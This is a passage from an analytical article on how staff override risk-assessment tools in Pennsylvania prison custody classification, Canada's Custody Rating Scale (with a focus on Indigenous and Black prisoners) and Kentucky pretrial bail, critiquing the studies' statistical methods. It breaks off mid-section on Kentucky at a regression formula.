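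The data lacked scores for offence severity and criminal history, so the researchers estimated them from the statutes under which each person had been convicted. Offence gravity scores range from 1 to 15, and a single statute can cover several. Diverting a service such as electricity, for example, scores from 1 to 3 depending on the amount stolen. The researchers gave everyone the maximum for their statute, so a person who stole very little received the same score as one who stole a lot.

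These errors make offence severity look less important than it is. They can also cause omitted-variable bias, even though the model appears to control for severity. For example, if one racial group had usually committed the more serious version of a crime, the model could attribute the effect of that difference to race.

### Two models of the same tool

Dhar and colleagues first used logistic regression to predict whether the initial classification put a person in high custody (level 4 or 5) or low custody (level 2 or 3). The odds of high custody roughly doubled with each extra point for institutional adjustment and were about four times as high for people with at least five escapes. Black people were much more likely than others to be in high custody, and women much less likely. The researchers ranked sex and race as the most important features in the model. At the yearly review, each additional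 disciplinary report multiplied the odds of high custody by about 3.5.

In the companion paper, the same team used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and got a very different ranking. The institutional adjustment score came first, with an importance of 0.24, followed by offence gravity (0.20), previous prison terms and criminal history. Being Black had an importance of about 0.03.

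Part of the conflict probably comes from how the methods measure importance. If a regression ranks features by coefficient size, it compares being Black or not with a single point of offence gravity. An odds ratio of 1.1 per point is small, but it compounds to about 3.8 over the 14 points between the least and most serious offences. The random forest's measure has the opposite bias, because it tends to favour features with many values over those with only two.

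Neither ranking shows that PACT uses race as an input. A model can give race a large weight because race is correlated with a factor that the tool uses but that is measured badly in the data. Such a tool could still have a large racial effect, but the remedy would be different.

### The override models

The researchers then modelled who received an override to a higher level, separately for the first classification and the yearly review. They did not model downward overrides, so the study cannot show whether staff were more willing to lower the level for one group than for another.

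| | First classification | Yearly review |
|---|---|---|
| Upward overrides | 253 | 2,797 |
| Demographic features with a significant association | Sex | Sex, Black, Hispanic, over 45, under 25 |
| Highest-ranked features | Female, American Indian, "Other" race, widowed | Female, under 25, problematic offence, separated |
| Performance of the model | Struggled to identify overrides | Better |

Many of the highest-ranked features have little to do with the Department's criteria. For first classifications, American Indian and "Other" race ranked near the top, but neither had a statistically significant association with overrides. These groups are small, so a few decisions can produce a large coefficient. The ranking therefore isn't a reliable list of the reasons staff had in mind.

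Dhar and colleagues use "times more likely" for odds ratios below 1 as well as above 1, so the phrase alone does not show that staff moved a demographic group up more often. For example, they use it for the chance that people over 45 go to high custody at first classification, but their discussion makes clear that older people were much less likely to do so.

Two variables in the models come close to the stated criteria. One is whether the person had committed a "problematic" offence, which includes murder, manslaughter and almost any sex offence. The Department drew up the list of problematic offences for decisions about outside work and housing, and it may not match the confidential override rules. The other variable is a history of at least five escapes, which very few people have. The researchers report odds ratios for both, but state statistical significance only for demographic features.

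A third variable counts how many of seven problems are in a person's history: drug use, alcohol use, aggression towards other prisoners, sexual offending, mental illness, escape and suicidal thoughts. Someone with drug and alcohol problems scores 2, the same as someone who has escaped and attacked other prisoners. Staff following the criteria would presumably treat these two people differently. A separate variable for each problem would have tested the criteria much better.

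### The score was not held fixed

The study's listed variables include neither the PACT score nor the level it recommended, so its override models do not compare people with equal scores. This is the most serious flaw for anyone who wants to know whether staff treated similar people alike, because the recommended level affects how far an override can raise a person's level.

Only 51 of the 13,815 people in the researchers' model of initial custody levels were at level 5, while 7,699 were at level 4. Staff probably moved few people from level 4 to level 5, so a group with many people at level 4 would tend to have fewer upward overrides even if staff treated everyone at a given level alike.

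Black people in Pennsylvania's prisons were more likely to be at the higher security levels, so they had less room to move up. Equal treatment could look like leniency towards them, and a real bias against them could go undetected. Women were more likely to be at the lower levels, so equal treatment could look like harshness towards them, and real leniency could go undetected.

Controlling for offence severity, criminal history and the other inputs reduces this problem, since those facts largely determine the score. If the tool adds up points for each input, a regression with all the true inputs might nearly hold the score fixed. But the researchers estimated two of the inputs from statutes and did not know the full formula. Part of any difference in scores would therefore remain, and it could be mistaken for an effect of sex, race or age.

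The data probably allowed a better comparison. To identify an upward override, the researchers must have had either the recommended and final levels or a record of the change. In their companion paper, they also used each person's initial custody level to predict the result of the yearly review. Adding the recommended level to the override models, or running a separate model for each recommended level, would have removed much of the ambiguity.

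### Rules, gangs and missing records

The researchers could not tell administrative overrides from discretionary ones, and they identify this as a question for future work. Most of the 253 and 2,797 overrides may have been mandatory, as in New Mexico, so a difference between groups could come from the rules rather than from staff. A strong association between problematic offences and overrides would be just as ambiguous, because staff could have used their discretion as the criteria intend, or a rule could have required the overrides.

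The records also had no information on gangs. According to Dhar and colleagues, the Department no longer collects it. But staff are supposed to consider gang affiliation under the November 2021 rules on sharing cells, so officers probably still know or suspect who belongs to a gang. Without a record of membership, the model could show a racial disparity even where staff had applied the gang criterion correctly. Adding such a record to the model might hide a real bias, because the same staff may have decided whom to record as a member.

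Many other records were incomplete, and each model could include only people with values for all its variables. The researchers warn that any bias in who had complete records would carry over to the results. In *Analyzing a Carceral Algorithm used by the Pennsylvania Department of Corrections* (2021), a historical study of PACT, the same team found errors and omissions in the wider data. In the companion paper, they left overrides out of their simulations because including them would have left only "a handful of people" with complete records of both classifications and both overrides.

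### What oversampling does to the estimates

Upward overrides were rare, especially at the first classification. To give the models more of them to learn from, the researchers used SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique. It takes a person who had an override, finds another who had one and has similar characteristics, and invents a new record somewhere between the two:

*x*ₙₑw = *x*₁ + *λ*(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

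where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two real records and *λ* is a random number between 0 and 1. A computer repeats this until the data contain as many people with overrides as without.

SMOTE can help to spot rare cases, but it causes trouble when testing whether a group difference is due to chance, because the regression counts every invented record as new evidence. Suppose staff moved up 250 people, of whom 20 were women, and did not move up another 13,500, of whom 810 were women. The odds ratio for women is 1.36, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.86 to 2.16, so these data are consistent with no difference between the sexes.

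Suppose a computer expands the 250 overrides to 13,500 while keeping the share of women at 8 per cent. The odds ratio stays at 1.36, but its interval narrows to between 1.24 and 1.50. An analyst would report a highly significant difference, even though the expansion added no information about any other prisoners.

Actual SMOTE data can also shift the odds ratio itself. The standard method treats yes-or-no facts as numbers. If one real person has a 1 for "Black" and another has a 0, a person invented from them can have a 0.4. A version called SMOTE-NC handles categories properly, but the researchers cite only the standard method. SMOTE also places invented people between real ones, which can make the people with overrides look more alike than they were.

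These problems affect the two override models unequally. The yearly review had about 11 times as many real overrides as the first classification, so its estimates should be much more precise. Its associations with race and age deserve more attention, though the true p-values are probably larger than those reported. At the first classification, overrides were not significantly associated with race, even though oversampling tends to exaggerate certainty. But with only 253 real cases, that result does not rule out a substantial disparity.

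Fitting the regression to the real records would have avoided the problem. Logistic regression does not need equal numbers of people with and without an override, and Firth's correction reduces bias in the estimates when events are very rare. An analyst who still wanted to oversample could draw repeated samples of real people, apply SMOTE to each and see how much the odds ratio varied. That variation would reflect the number of prisoners rather than the number of invented records.

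### Why poor prediction is hard to interpret

Dhar and colleagues describe their findings on overrides as "less conclusive", partly because their models of overrides were less accurate. Staff may have responded to gang membership, bed space or other facts missing from the data, so low accuracy does not prove that they acted arbitrarily or departed from the rules.

Rare events also make a model look poor on some measures and good on others. With 250 overrides among 13,750 people, a model that identified 80 per cent of the overrides and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of everyone else would flag 200 people correctly and 2,700 incorrectly. Only 7 per cent of its flags would be right, compared with 80 per cent on data balanced by oversampling. The researchers report accuracy before and after balancing for their model of the four custody levels, but only one set of results for each override model.

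### When an override affects the next score

Because Pennsylvania reclassifies people every year, an unfair override can affect later scores. Dhar and colleagues cite earlier research that found a strong positive correlation between custody level and rule violations. Some of that correlation must arise because people who are more likely to break rules are placed in higher custody. But closer supervision may also lead guards to notice and report more misconduct, which then counts at the next review.

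Suppose staff unfairly move more of group B to level 4 at the first classification, and closer supervision there leads to more disciplinary reports. A year later, PACT itself may recommend level 4 for those people. An equal-score comparison would then show no disparity, because the score already reflects the earlier unfairness. An analyst with several years of records could take people who had the same first score and compare the later disciplinary reports of those staff moved up with the reports of those they did not.

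The researchers had no yearly records for individuals, so they could only simulate repeated classification. They also tested how stable the first classification was by replacing one of a real person's characteristics with that of someone else at the same level. This changed the predicted level for a significant number of people at levels 2, 3 and 4, and results varied even more at level 5. The simulation tested the random forest rather than PACT itself, so some of the instability may come from the model. If PACT is similarly sensitive, some overrides may correct errors in the recorded facts, and comparing people with the same score would reveal this only if the records were accurate.

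### Later work

The team's later publications focus on the tool rather than the overrides. *Carceral algorithms and the history of control* (Massaro, Dhar and colleagues, 2022), published in *Big Data & Society*, traces how the Department designed PACT to put control ahead of rehabilitation. In his undergraduate thesis, *Algorithmic Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Dhar (2022) concluded that the tool failed his definitions of fairness for age, gender and race and was to some degree arbitrary. The project has also collected oral histories, according to the abstract of a talk, *Criminal Punishment Algorithms Keep Us Stuck in the Past*. Interviews could help explain how people experience an override, but they could not establish how often staff depart from the criteria.

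The Department's override form may contain the data that the 2021 study lacked. If staff record the PACT level, the final level and the reason for each change, an analyst could separate required overrides from discretionary ones and compare groups at the same score. The Department could give researchers those fields without disclosing how many points PACT assigns for a past escape.

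## Prison security levels in Canada

The Correctional Service of Canada runs the prisons for people serving sentences of two years or more. Since 1994, staff nationwide have scored new arrivals on the Custody Rating Scale, which recommends minimum, medium or maximum security. Staff then decide whether to follow the recommendation. The Service has published the scale's items and points, as well as tables that compare the recommended level with the final one. The Pennsylvania study lacked such tables.

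Much of the concern about these overrides involves Indigenous people (First Nations, Inuit and Métis). According to *Systemic Barriers* (2022), an audit of the Service by the Auditor General of Canada, they made up about 4 per cent of Canadian adults but 27 per cent of federal offenders in 2020–21. Black people made up 3 per cent of the population and 8 per cent of federal offenders.

### The Custody Rating Scale

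The scale has two parts, which staff score separately. Institutional Adjustment covers behaviour in prison, and Security Risk covers danger to the public. Both include "street stability", a judgement of how settled the person's life was outside prison.

| Institutional Adjustment | Points | Security Risk | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past incidents in prison | 0 to 88 | Prior convictions | 0 to 15 |
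| Escape history | 0 to 28 | Most severe outstanding charge | 0 to 35 |
| Street stability | 0 to 32 | Severity of current offence | 12 to 69 |
| Alcohol and drug use | 0 to 6 | Sentence length | 5 to 65 |
| Age at sentencing | 0 to 24 | Street stability | 0 to 20 |
| | | Earlier releases on parole or by statute | 0 to 63 |
| | | Age at first federal admission | 0 to 30 |

The cut-offs appear in a study by the Service's own researchers, McKendy, Woodard and Keown (2023), in *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Women Offenders*. The scale recommends minimum security for people with at most 85 points for adjustment and at most 63 for risk. It recommends maximum security for anyone with at least 95 for adjustment or at least 134 for risk, and medium security for everyone else. (The study prints a maximum of 36 points for alcohol and drug use, but the form allows only 6.)

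The adjustment score depends mostly on past incidents. Someone with no recorded incidents can score at most 90 points, too few for maximum security on that part of the scale. The medium range for adjustment is only nine points wide, and just 8 of the 708 newly sentenced women in the study fell into it.

Age strongly affects the risk score. Suppose two women with no criminal record and average street stability each receive a three-year sentence for a serious offence. Each gets 36 points for the offence, 5 for the sentence and 5 for street stability, for a total of 46. A woman of 35 gets no points for her age at first federal admission, so the scale recommends minimum security. A woman of 25 gets another 30, which raises her total to 76 and the recommendation to medium. The Auditor General of Canada points out that this weighting can disadvantage Indigenous and Black people, who are younger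 on average when they enter federal custody.

The scale was also developed on a narrower population than it now covers. According to the Correctional Service of Canada's *Revalidation of the custody rating scale for aboriginal and non-aboriginal women offenders* (2012), the scale was developed on a sample of non-Aboriginal men. In 2014, the Service considered a version with different weights for women but did not adopt it.

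### The officer's assessment

After scoring the scale, a parole officer rates the person's institutional adjustment, escape risk and risk to public safety as low, moderate or high. The officer then recommends a security level, and the head of the prison or a district director usually makes the final decision.

These three ratings are much broader than the eight grounds on the Washington form. Two of them also cover the same subjects as the scale's two parts, so an override can count the same facts twice, as in Washington. To find out whether that happened, an analyst has to read the officer's written assessment.

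### A rule that works in one direction

Canadian law requires the Service to consider the systemic and background factors that affect Indigenous people when deciding their security level. These factors, which the Service calls Indigenous social history, include a person's circumstances and historical injustices such as dispossession and the loss of cultural identity. In June 2019, Parliament amended the Corrections and Conditional Release Act so that staff may consider these factors in a risk assessment only if they could lower the person's assessed risk.

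The rule forbids officers to choose a higher security level after considering social history than they would have chosen without it. A record of security levels contains only the level chosen after considering social history, so it cannot show whether an officer broke the rule in a particular case.

The rule gives staff a reason to choose a lower level for Indigenous people that does not apply to others. An analyst comparing people with equal scores should therefore expect somewhat fewer upward overrides and somewhat more downward ones for Indigenous people, if the groups are otherwise alike. Equal rates could mean that staff were ignoring social history. Staff may still move an Indigenous person up for other reasons, such as a recent escape.

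Social history can be hard to separate from other reasons. Suppose a man began drinking after a childhood in foster care, and an officer moves him to a higher security level because of his drinking. The officer may see the drinking as a present risk, while the man's lawyer may see his social history being counted against him. The Custody Rating Scale raises a similar problem. McKendy and colleagues found that 91 per cent of newly sentenced Indigenous women scored points for alcohol and drug use. Woodard, McKendy and Keown (2023) reported a figure of 61 per cent for non-Indigenous women in *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Non-Indigenous Women Offenders*.

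### The 2022 audit

The auditors examined 13,647 men and 1,170 women who entered federal custody between April 2018 and December 2021. Staff had overridden the scale in 30 per cent of security assessments, and almost half of the overrides were upward. The Auditor General of Canada gives these rates:

| Override | Indigenous | Non-Indigenous |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum recommendation raised, women | 53% | 27% |
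| Minimum recommendation raised, men | 46% | 33% |
| Medium recommendation lowered | 10% | 19% |

The non-Indigenous figure in the second row may include women, because the audit describes that group only as "offenders". The last row does not separate men from women.

The audit doesn't give the number of people who received each recommendation, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference among women. Even with only 100 women in each group, a gap between 53 and 27 per cent would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

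These comparisons group people by recommended level, not by risk score. A minimum recommendation covers scores from 17, the lowest possible, to 63, so part of the disparity could come from grouping different scores together. The audit also does not compare people who met the same criteria for an override, so its rates establish a disparity but not its cause.

For Black men and women, the audit reports only that most overrides lowered the recommended security level. This is weak evidence that staff treated them leniently. The scale recommended higher levels for Black men than for white men, so more Black men could be moved down and fewer could be moved up.

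Security level affects when people are released. The audit notes that people who start in minimum security are more likely to get parole by the time they are first eligible. Staff move some people to lower security later in their sentences, but often reassess them late. Only 34 per cent of the Indigenous people in the audit's sample got a new security assessment within the required 30 days of finishing a programme.

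### Reading the case files

The auditors also read 20 files of Indigenous people whom staff had placed at a higher level than the scale recommended. Staff had based every override on security risk. Policy required them to consider whether culturally appropriate or restorative options, such as working with an Elder or living at a healing lodge, could reduce that risk, but none of the files showed that staff had considered this.

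Under the Service's guidance, officers are expected to examine a person's social history, analyse how it affected their actions, identify suitable options and write down their reasoning. Someone reading the files can check each step and find failures that override rates don't reveal. An officer may have considered a healing lodge without mentioning it, but leaving out the explanation would still breach the guidance.

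The auditors chose the 20 files deliberately rather than at random, and may have picked the kind of case in which the failure was most common, so the result doesn't show how common it was overall. If they had drawn the files at random and found none that complied, they could have been 95 per cent confident that fewer than 14 per cent of all such files did.

The review shows that 20 overrides went ahead without a step that policy required. A manager has to approve every override, so that approval was not a reliable check. The auditors also found that the Service did not monitor whether staff had properly considered social history. The review cannot show that this omission caused the overrides, because officers may have ignored restorative options just as often for people they left in minimum security. Nor does it show that anyone used social history to raise a person's risk, which the 2019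 amendment forbids.

A stronger review would randomly sample people with the same recommendation, some moved up and some not. Two readers could score each file separately, without knowing the final level, to see how often they agreed. If they found no compliant file among 60 chosen at random, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of files complied.

### Equal totals, unequal overrides

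The two 2023 studies of women allow a more detailed comparison. They cover women who began a new federal sentence between April 2013 and March 2019, just before the amendment on social history, so they can show how staff treated Indigenous women but not whether staff later followed the new rule.

| Recommendation and override | Indigenous women | Non-Indigenous women |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, raised | 98 of 252 (39%) | 206 of 812 (25%) |
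| Medium, raised | 9 of 371 (2%) | 11 of 524 (2%) |
| Medium, lowered | 67 of 371 (18%) | 204 of 524 (39%) |
| Maximum, lowered | 40 of 85 (47%) | 23 of 78 (29%) |
| All women, raised | 107 of 708 (15%) | 217 of 1,414 (15%) |
| All women, lowered | 107 of 708 (15%) | 227 of 1,414 (16%) |

Staff raised 39 per cent of minimum recommendations for Indigenous women and 25 per cent for other women. The odds of being raised were 1.9 times as high for Indigenous women, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 2.5. The last two rows alone do not show this difference, because overrides for Indigenous women were evenly split, with 107 up and 107 down, and the total rates were almost the same as for other women.

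Pooling the separate results for minimum and medium recommendations gives an odds ratio of 1.8 for an upward override, comparing Indigenous women with other women. The ratio is 0.98 when the recommended level is ignored, because staff mostly raised women from minimum security and fewer Indigenous women had a minimum recommendation (36 per cent, compared with 57 per cent of other women).

The difference in downward overrides is larger. Staff lowered medium recommendations about half as often for Indigenous women as for other women. They lowered maximum recommendations more often for Indigenous women (47 per cent) than for other women (29 per cent), though those groups are small. Overrides therefore moved Indigenous women towards medium security from both minimum and maximum.

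If staff had overridden each recommendation for Indigenous women at the same rates as for other women, about 330 of the 708 would have started in minimum security, but only 221 did. This calculation measures the disparity but doesn't show that all of those women belonged in minimum security.

Regional differences also make the national totals misleading. In four of the five regions, staff raised the security level of a larger share of Indigenous women than of other women. In Ontario, for example, they raised it for 21 per cent of Indigenous women and 16 per cent of others. The national rates are equal because two-thirds of the Indigenous women entered custody in the Prairie region, where upward overrides were least common. Among non-Indigenous women, the share raised varied from 11 per cent in the Prairies to 27 per cent in the Pacific region. Woodard and colleagues could not explain the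 regional differences. Some of this variation probably reflects local habits rather than differences between the women.

The studies also cover women who returned to prison after the authorities revoked their release. Staff raised 41 of 56 minimum-security recommendations for Indigenous women in this group (73 per cent) and 66 of 99 for other women (67 per cent). The gap could easily be due to chance. In both groups, staff may have been responding to the failed release itself.

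### Accounting for other ratings

When people enter federal custody, staff also rate their "dynamic need" as low, medium or high. This rating covers crime-related problems that programmes can address, such as substance abuse and family difficulties. It is the closest measure in the tables to what officers might have considered when making an override, though it is not a formal criterion for one.

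The published counts allow a comparison among women with the same recommendation and the same level of need. In the appendix for non-Indigenous women, the columns for those raised to medium and those who stayed at medium appear to be swapped, because their totals match the main table only when the columns are switched. The figures below correct this and exclude the few women whom staff moved to maximum security.

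| Recommendation and need | Indigenous women | Non-Indigenous women |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, medium need: raised | 27 of 96 (28%) | 86 of 403 (21%) |
| Minimum, high need: raised | 69 of 137 (50%) | 118 of 222 (53%) |
| Medium, medium need: lowered | 26 of 70 (37%) | 80 of 184 (43%) |
| Medium, high need: lowered | 36 of 286 (13%) | 60 of 263 (23%) |

Accounting for need ratings removes much of the disparity in upward overrides, lowering the pooled odds ratio for raising a minimum recommendation from 1.9 to about 1.1. Staff raised the recommendation for about half of the high-need women in each group, but a larger share of the Indigenous women with minimum recommendations had a high-need rating.

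Need explains less of the disparity in downward overrides. Among women with a medium recommendation, the odds of having it lowered were about a third as high for Indigenous women as for others, and a little under three-fifths as high when comparing women with the same level of need. Adjusting for the intake rating of criminal history instead of need gives similar results, with an odds ratio of about 1.3 for raising a minimum recommendation and 0.6 for lowering a medium one.

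Need may not justify the disparity, because staff rate need during the same intake process that sets the security level. If they rate Indigenous women as needier on the same evidence, holding need fixed hides that bias. Even an accurate rating raises a legal question for decisions made after June 2019. Addiction and family breakdown can be part of a woman's social history, and the law bars staff from using that history to rate her as a higher risk. An analyst should therefore report the disparity both with and without need held fixed. The figure with need held fixed is closer to a test of whether staff treated women with similar ratings alike, and the figure without it may be closer to what the new rule is meant to prevent.

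### Overrides among men

The Correctional Service of Canada's *Concordance Between the Custody Rating Scale (CRS) and Offender Security Level (OSL)* (2023) covers 23,007 men who began new sentences between 2013 and 2019. Indigenous and Black men were less likely than white men to have an override to a higher security level and more likely to have one to a lower level. The Service concluded that overrides had somewhat reduced racial disparities.

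Those rates do not control for the recommended level, so they have the same problem as the Pennsylvania models. The scale recommended minimum security for 38 per cent of white men, 19 per cent of Indigenous men and 18 per cent of Black men. The study does not break down overrides by both race and recommendation, but its other figures allow a rough correction.

Across all men, staff raised 36.5 per cent of minimum recommendations and 1.1 per cent of medium ones. They lowered 14.2 per cent of medium recommendations and 41.1 per cent of maximum ones. Multiplying these rates by the number of men in each group with each recommendation gives the number of overrides expected if race made no difference. The expected numbers below are approximate because the Service published rounded percentages.

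| | White | Indigenous | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 12,698 | 5,967 | 1,813 |
| Raised | 1,840 (14%) | 459 (8%) | 164 (9%) |
| Expected to be raised | 1,830 | 450 | 130 |
| Lowered | 1,560 (12%) | 931 (16%) | 297 (16%) |
| Expected to be lowered | 1,470 | 1,020 | 330 |

The apparent leniency towards Indigenous men largely disappears. Staff raised about as many Indigenous men as expected and lowered about 90 fewer than expected. Staff made about 30 more upward overrides for Black men than expected, although most overrides for Black men were downward, as in the audit. The extra upward overrides could have been from minimum or medium security, but either way staff raised Black men more often than average at the same recommended level.

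The Service is right that the overall gap narrowed. Under the scale's recommendations, the share of men at minimum security was 19 percentage points higher among white men than among Indigenous men. After overrides, the difference was 14 points. But overrides tend to move people towards medium security, which narrows gaps between groups even if staff ignore race. If staff had overridden each recommended level at the same average rates for both groups, about 31 per cent of white men and 21 per cent of Indigenous men would have been in minimum security, a gap of roughly 11 points. The actual overrides therefore narrowed the gap less than equal treatment at each recommended level would have.

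The audit found that staff raised minimum-security recommendations more often for Indigenous men in 2018–2021, while these figures suggest little difference in 2013–2019. Practice may have changed, or the auditors may have counted cases differently.

### Do overrides improve prediction?

The Correctional Service of Canada defends its officers' judgement partly by arguing that final levels predict trouble in prison at least about as well as the scale does. It uses the accuracy measure described earlier, on which 0.5 is no better than chance. The figures for men come from the Service's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2023) and *Validation of the Custody Rating Scale for Black Men Offenders* (2023).

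| New sentences | Incident: scale | Incident: final level | Charge: scale | Charge: final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous women | 0.641 | 0.711 | 0.675 | 0.730 |
| Non-Indigenous women | 0.643 | 0.720 | 0.660 | 0.744 |
| Indigenous men | 0.700 | 0.682 | 0.683 | 0.661 |
| Black men | 0.697 | 0.691 | 0.702 | 0.684 |

The final security level predicted incidents and disciplinary charges better than the scale did for women, but slightly worse for Indigenous and Black men. The Service calls the men's results similar and treats them as evidence that professional judgement works, but they give no reason to prefer staff judgement to the scale if staff override about a quarter of recommendations without improving prediction.

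The women's results are more favourable, but the final security level can affect the outcomes it is supposed to predict. As in Pennsylvania, closer supervision may uncover more misconduct, and medium security may also lead to more conflict. McKendy and colleagues acknowledge that placement may influence behaviour.

A made-up case shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 women have a minimum recommendation, and each has a 30 per cent chance of a charge in minimum security and a 60 per cent chance in medium. Staff pick 300 of them at random and move them to medium. On average, 180 of the 300 women in medium security then get a charge, as do 210 of the 700 in minimum. The scale gives every woman the same recommendation, so its accuracy is 0.5. The final level has an accuracy of 0.63, even though staff used no information about the women to choose whom to move.

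The actual charges are consistent with officers having judged these women well, but medium security itself could also have produced more charges. Among Indigenous women recommended for minimum security, 64 per cent of those moved to medium received a charge, compared with 31 per cent of those who stayed in minimum. Among those recommended for medium, 37 per cent of those moved down received a charge, compared with 79 per cent of those who stayed.

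Two details of how the researchers counted outcomes strengthen the second explanation. They counted incidents and charges over the rest of each woman's sentence rather than over a fixed period. Women in minimum security tend to get parole sooner, so they have less time in prison to be involved in incidents or charged. The researchers also counted incidents in which a woman was the victim. If someone attacked her in medium security, the attack would make her placement there look more accurate.

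Behaviour after release offers a partial check, because it happens outside the prison where staff placed the woman. The Service did not use it to validate the scale, which is not meant to predict conduct in the community, but the researchers report the figures. For Indigenous women, the final level was no better than the scale at predicting whether the authorities would revoke their release (0.583 compared with 0.588). For non-Indigenous women, it was somewhat better (0.641 compared with 0.610). This suggests that officers recognised something useful about non-Indigenous women that was not in the scale, with weaker evidence that they did so for Indigenous women. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the differences are small and the women spent different lengths of time on release.

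There is also evidence against a large effect of placement on charges. Among women who returned after a revoked release, the final level predicted charges no better than the scale did, even though staff had overridden more than a third of the scale's recommendations. Any such effect did not improve the predictions from the men's final levels either. If medium and maximum security produce more charges, the overrides of Indigenous and Black men were less accurate than they appear in the table.

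The outcomes do not show whether staff were harsher on Indigenous women. Of the Indigenous women whom staff moved up, 64 per cent got a charge, compared with 50 per cent of the non-Indigenous women moved up. One might expect the opposite if staff had needed less evidence to move Indigenous women up. But Indigenous women who stayed in minimum security also had more charges than other women there, 31 per cent compared with 19 per cent. The difference could reflect their behaviour, how guards responded to it, or both.

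### Changes since the audit

At the end of the audit period, the Service began requiring more senior management oversight when staff override the scale for Indigenous people. This oversight can help if managers check that officers have considered social history, but a manager's signature had not ensured this in the 20 files. The Service was also working with universities and Indigenous peoples on a new risk assessment process.

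The Auditor General of Canada recommended that the Correctional Service of Canada review the scale with help from outside experts and monitor how often, and why, staff override it. The Service agreed. Its *Initial custody placements of federally sentenced black men* (2022) reports that the Service also agreed to test the scale on Black men, which nobody had done before. Researchers within the Service carried out the resulting studies, which appeared in 2023, and concluded that the scale remained valid for new arrivals in each group.

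The studies of women report how often staff overrode the scale, but not why. Officers already write their reasons in their assessments. If the Service coded these reasons and published them by group and recommended level, analysts could check whether staff moved Indigenous and non-Indigenous people to higher security levels for the same reasons, and how often a person's social history led to a lower level.

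## Bail decisions in Kentucky

In Kentucky, a judge decides whether a person awaiting trial must pay to leave jail. In June 2011, the state made release without payment the default for people with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could still override the default and require money. The state's court records identify the judge in each case, so an analyst can check whether a racial gap in overrides comes from stricter judges hearing more Black defendants' cases or from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently.

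### What the 2011 law required

House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011. It added *Pretrial release and bail options*, a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes under which a judge must consider whether a defendant is a flight risk, unlikely to appear for trial or likely to endanger the public. If the risk is low, the judge "shall" release the person on their own recognizance (a promise to return) or on an unsecured bond, which requires no money up front. A later copy of the statutes has the same default for moderate risk, but the judge must also consider conditions such as GPS monitoring. There is no default for high risk.

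The grounds for refusing release are broad. Under another section of the statutes, *Release on personal recognizance or unsecured bail bond*, a judge may refuse if release would not reasonably assure that the person appears, or if the person is a flight risk or a danger to others. For certain drug charges that usually lead to probation, *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense* also requires the court to document its reasons. But the economist Alex Albright reports in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) that for most overrides, a judge only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court employee on the phone.

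These grounds are hard to test because the score already predicts missed court dates and rearrest. A Washington case manager who ticks "known gang affiliation" adds a fact that is not on the form, but a Kentucky judge who says "flight risk" may only be disagreeing with the score without saying why. Most people come back to court, even among those with the worst scores. In 2018, 63 per cent of released defendants at the highest risk of missing court appeared, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*.

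The statute also ties the default to the defendant's risk, not directly to the score. By 2014, the Kentucky Revised Statutes required judges to consider the risk assessment "along with" other factors. A judge who thought a low-scoring defendant was likely to flee could therefore claim to be applying the law. Researchers nevertheless count money bail for a defendant with a low or moderate score as an override, and the same definition is used here.

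### What the judge hears

From March 2011 to June 2013, pretrial officers, who are court employees, scored defendants using the same version of the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment. It had 12 yes-or-no questions and a maximum score of 24 points. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high.

Suppose a man has no verified local address (2 points), a past misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2). He scores 6, which is moderate. Another pending case would add 7 points, bringing his score to 13, which is still moderate. The current charge adds one point if it is a serious felony and none otherwise.

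The officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail and reported the risk level but not the points. The judge decided in a few minutes, without seeing the defendant and before any prosecutor had reviewed the charges. Albright listened to eight calls that were on the state's website in 2019. In each, the officer gave the defendant's name, age, risk information and charges, and described the incident using the police report. Officers did not state the defendant's race, but a name and county can suggest it, and the judges' forms listed it at the time of the reform.

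### Small effects on release

Megan Stevenson evaluated the reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of people released before trial rose only slightly. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the increase at 4 percentage points and estimated that it would have been 37 points if judges had followed the recommendations.

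In Albright's data, about 90 per cent of cases had a low or moderate score, for which the recommendation was release without money bail. Judges released 31 per cent of these people without money bail before the reform, and the recommendation raised that share by about 15 points. Judges therefore still overrode the recommendation in more than half of these cases, either demanding money or refusing release. That is far above the 5 to 15 per cent norm for discretionary overrides in prisons.

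The release rate rose by less than the change in bail, partly because some people given money bail pay it and go home. Someone who no longer has to pay $500 to go home is better off, but the release rate stays the same.

Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased after the reform. According to Criminal Legal News, judges gradually returned to their old habits, and by 2016 more than half of the initial gain in release had disappeared. The Intercept (2020) reported that judges who ignored the scores faced no oversight or penalty.

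Stevenson found that the reform had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention once she accounted for different trends across regions. Rural Kentucky is mostly white, so without that adjustment, a change in rural bail practice could look like a change in how judges treated Black people.

### Comparing defendants before the same judge

Bail practice varies widely between counties. *Justice on a Budget*, an article in the *Kentucky Law Journal*, reports that 17 per cent of defendants in Boyd County were released without financial conditions in 2018, compared with 65 per cent in neighbouring Lawrence County. If Black defendants more often live where judges are strict, the statewide figures will show a racial gap even if every judge ignores race.

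Suppose two judges each see 1,000 people with moderate scores. Judge 1 works in a mostly white county and Judge 2 in a city.

| | White: people | White: overrides | Black: people | Black: overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Judge 2 | 500 | 350 (70%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |
| Both | 1,400 | 710 (51%) | 600 | 390 (65%) |

The overall gap is 14 percentage points, although neither judge treats the two groups differently. To remove the differences between judges, an analyst can give each judge a separate baseline in a regression:

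*O*ᵢⱼ = *α*ⱼ + *βB*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

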